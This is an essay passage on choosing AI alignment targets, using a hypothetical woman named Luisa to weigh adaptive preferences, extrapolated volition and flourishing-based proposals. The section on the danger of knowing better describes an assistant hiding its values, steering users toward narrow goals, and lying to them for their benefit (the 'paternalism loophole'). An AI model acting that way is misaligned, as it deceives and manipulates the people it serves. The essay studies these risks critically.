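Here P(c) is the probability that someone chooses option c, EU(c) is how much they can expect to value it, and β measures how consistent their choices are. Suppose Luisa chooses her stall over the class 19 times out of 20, and β is 1. Odds of 19 to 1 imply that she values the stall about 2.9 units more, because the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.9. We would get the same figure if she had tried the class and hated it, had never imagined enjoying it, or was afraid of her husband. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but we still couldn't tell which of these explanations was true.

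Others had already proposed targets that go beyond present wants. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. In 2020 Iason Gabriel argued for aligning AI systems with what they morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

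Luisa's case shows two more difficulties. If her village defines what the system ought to do, it may decide that women shouldn't study. Extrapolation avoids that, but its result may depend on how we do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. They doubt that these would all reach the same conclusions, even if nobody made a mistake. One extrapolated Luisa might become a novelist, while another might come to agree with her grandmother about books.

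Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss adaptation, citing Sen and Nussbaum. When a person's preferences change because she learns something, a system can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But they point out that adaptation needn't make preferences better informed, so that aim gives the system no reason to favour either her earlier or her later preferences. If the system serves her current preferences instead, it risks shifting them in undesirable ways.

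They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a *good assistant*, which people would have to agree on together. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what someone values. It helps her make informed choices without trying to optimise her life, and it lets her values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating her. They also argue that developers already do something like this, because the people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

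A good assistant would probably tell Luisa about the class, answer her questions and then drop the subject, which is a modest form of widening. But much depends on who agrees on the standards. People who have learned to expect little might ask only for an assistant that does as they say, just as they might leave things off a list of capabilities.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways current methods assume that wants don't change. Developers train a system towards a fixed set of values or preferences, and personalised assistants then aim at whatever they currently infer the user prefers. A personalised assistant that has learned that Luisa ignores lessons may stop showing her any, giving her even less chance to change her mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that aiming to satisfy preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency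 from one that satisfies their preferences by shaping them.

Some of the replacements aim at flourishing. Ruan defines value as a contribution to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, so an assistant that left Luisa's options as narrow as before would create little value, however satisfied she was. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively support flourishing in a way that users decide for themselves. Its authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

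Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences for a different reason. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore make competence the objective and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that approval cannot override. They also worry that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach might let people with bad values negotiate standards that favor those values.

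Their proposal would help Luisa if she wrongly believed that adults can't learn to read, because an accurate assistant would correct her. It would help less if she knew the facts and didn't care, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal define success, and her goal is to sell vegetables. "Aspirations" in their title mainly means what people hope for from AI when they reflect, rather than what they hope for from their lives.

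### The danger of knowing better

An assistant that aims at flourishing may start to overrule the person it serves. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that a system could hide its own values, push users towards a narrow set of goals and justify this as kindness. They therefore distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a user asks a system to help align her actions with her deeper goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else chooses the goals.

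Consented guidance works well for a man who wants to stop scrolling at midnight and asks for help, because his habits frustrate a deeper goal. But Luisa's deeper goals agree with her habits, so she has no reason to ask for guidance, and the assistant would have no permission to suggest anything. The safeguard is therefore weakest for people whose wants have adapted most thoroughly.

An AI assistant trained only on outcomes could learn to overcome Luisa's reluctance by deceiving her, for instance by telling her falsely that all her friends had already enrolled. Kazeev and Phan call this the "paternalism loophole". If inflated confidence makes a patient stick to a treatment, an AI trained this way will learn to inflate it. Kazeev and Phan would allow the assistant to choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but not to lie to Luisa, however much she would gain.

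Even an honest assistant isn't neutral when it widens someone's wants. It can show Luisa only a few of the lives she might lead, and its designers will have influenced which ones. A council that gets this wrong affects one village, but a popular assistant could give all its users the same narrow idea of the lives open to them. Laukkonen and colleagues note that more than a billion people use AI systems every month. That is a good reason to want many different assistants, and to let families, religions and local groups offer experiences of their own.

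Leaving Luisa alone isn't neutral either, since the old school rule then still determines what she considers. The trouble is mostly with requiring her to try the class first. If the assistant withheld help until she did, it would be using her poverty to make her attend. It could instead help her at once and also offer the class, which she could turn down as often as she liked.

MacAskill's larger proposal is similar. In *Better Futures* (2025), he warns against committing today to any particular vision of an ideal future, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. He would rather aim for *viatopia*, a state of society from which people can reach something near the best. He thinks such a society would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, many moral views, thoughtful ways of making big decisions, and many possible futures still open.

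For someone like Luisa, keeping the future open would mean that her assistant still mentions the class occasionally and that nobody makes her contentment permanent. If she asked it to stop mentioning the class, it should stop, since she could change her mind later. But if she asked it to edit her so that she could never want to read, there would be a good case for making her wait, because she couldn't change her mind afterwards.
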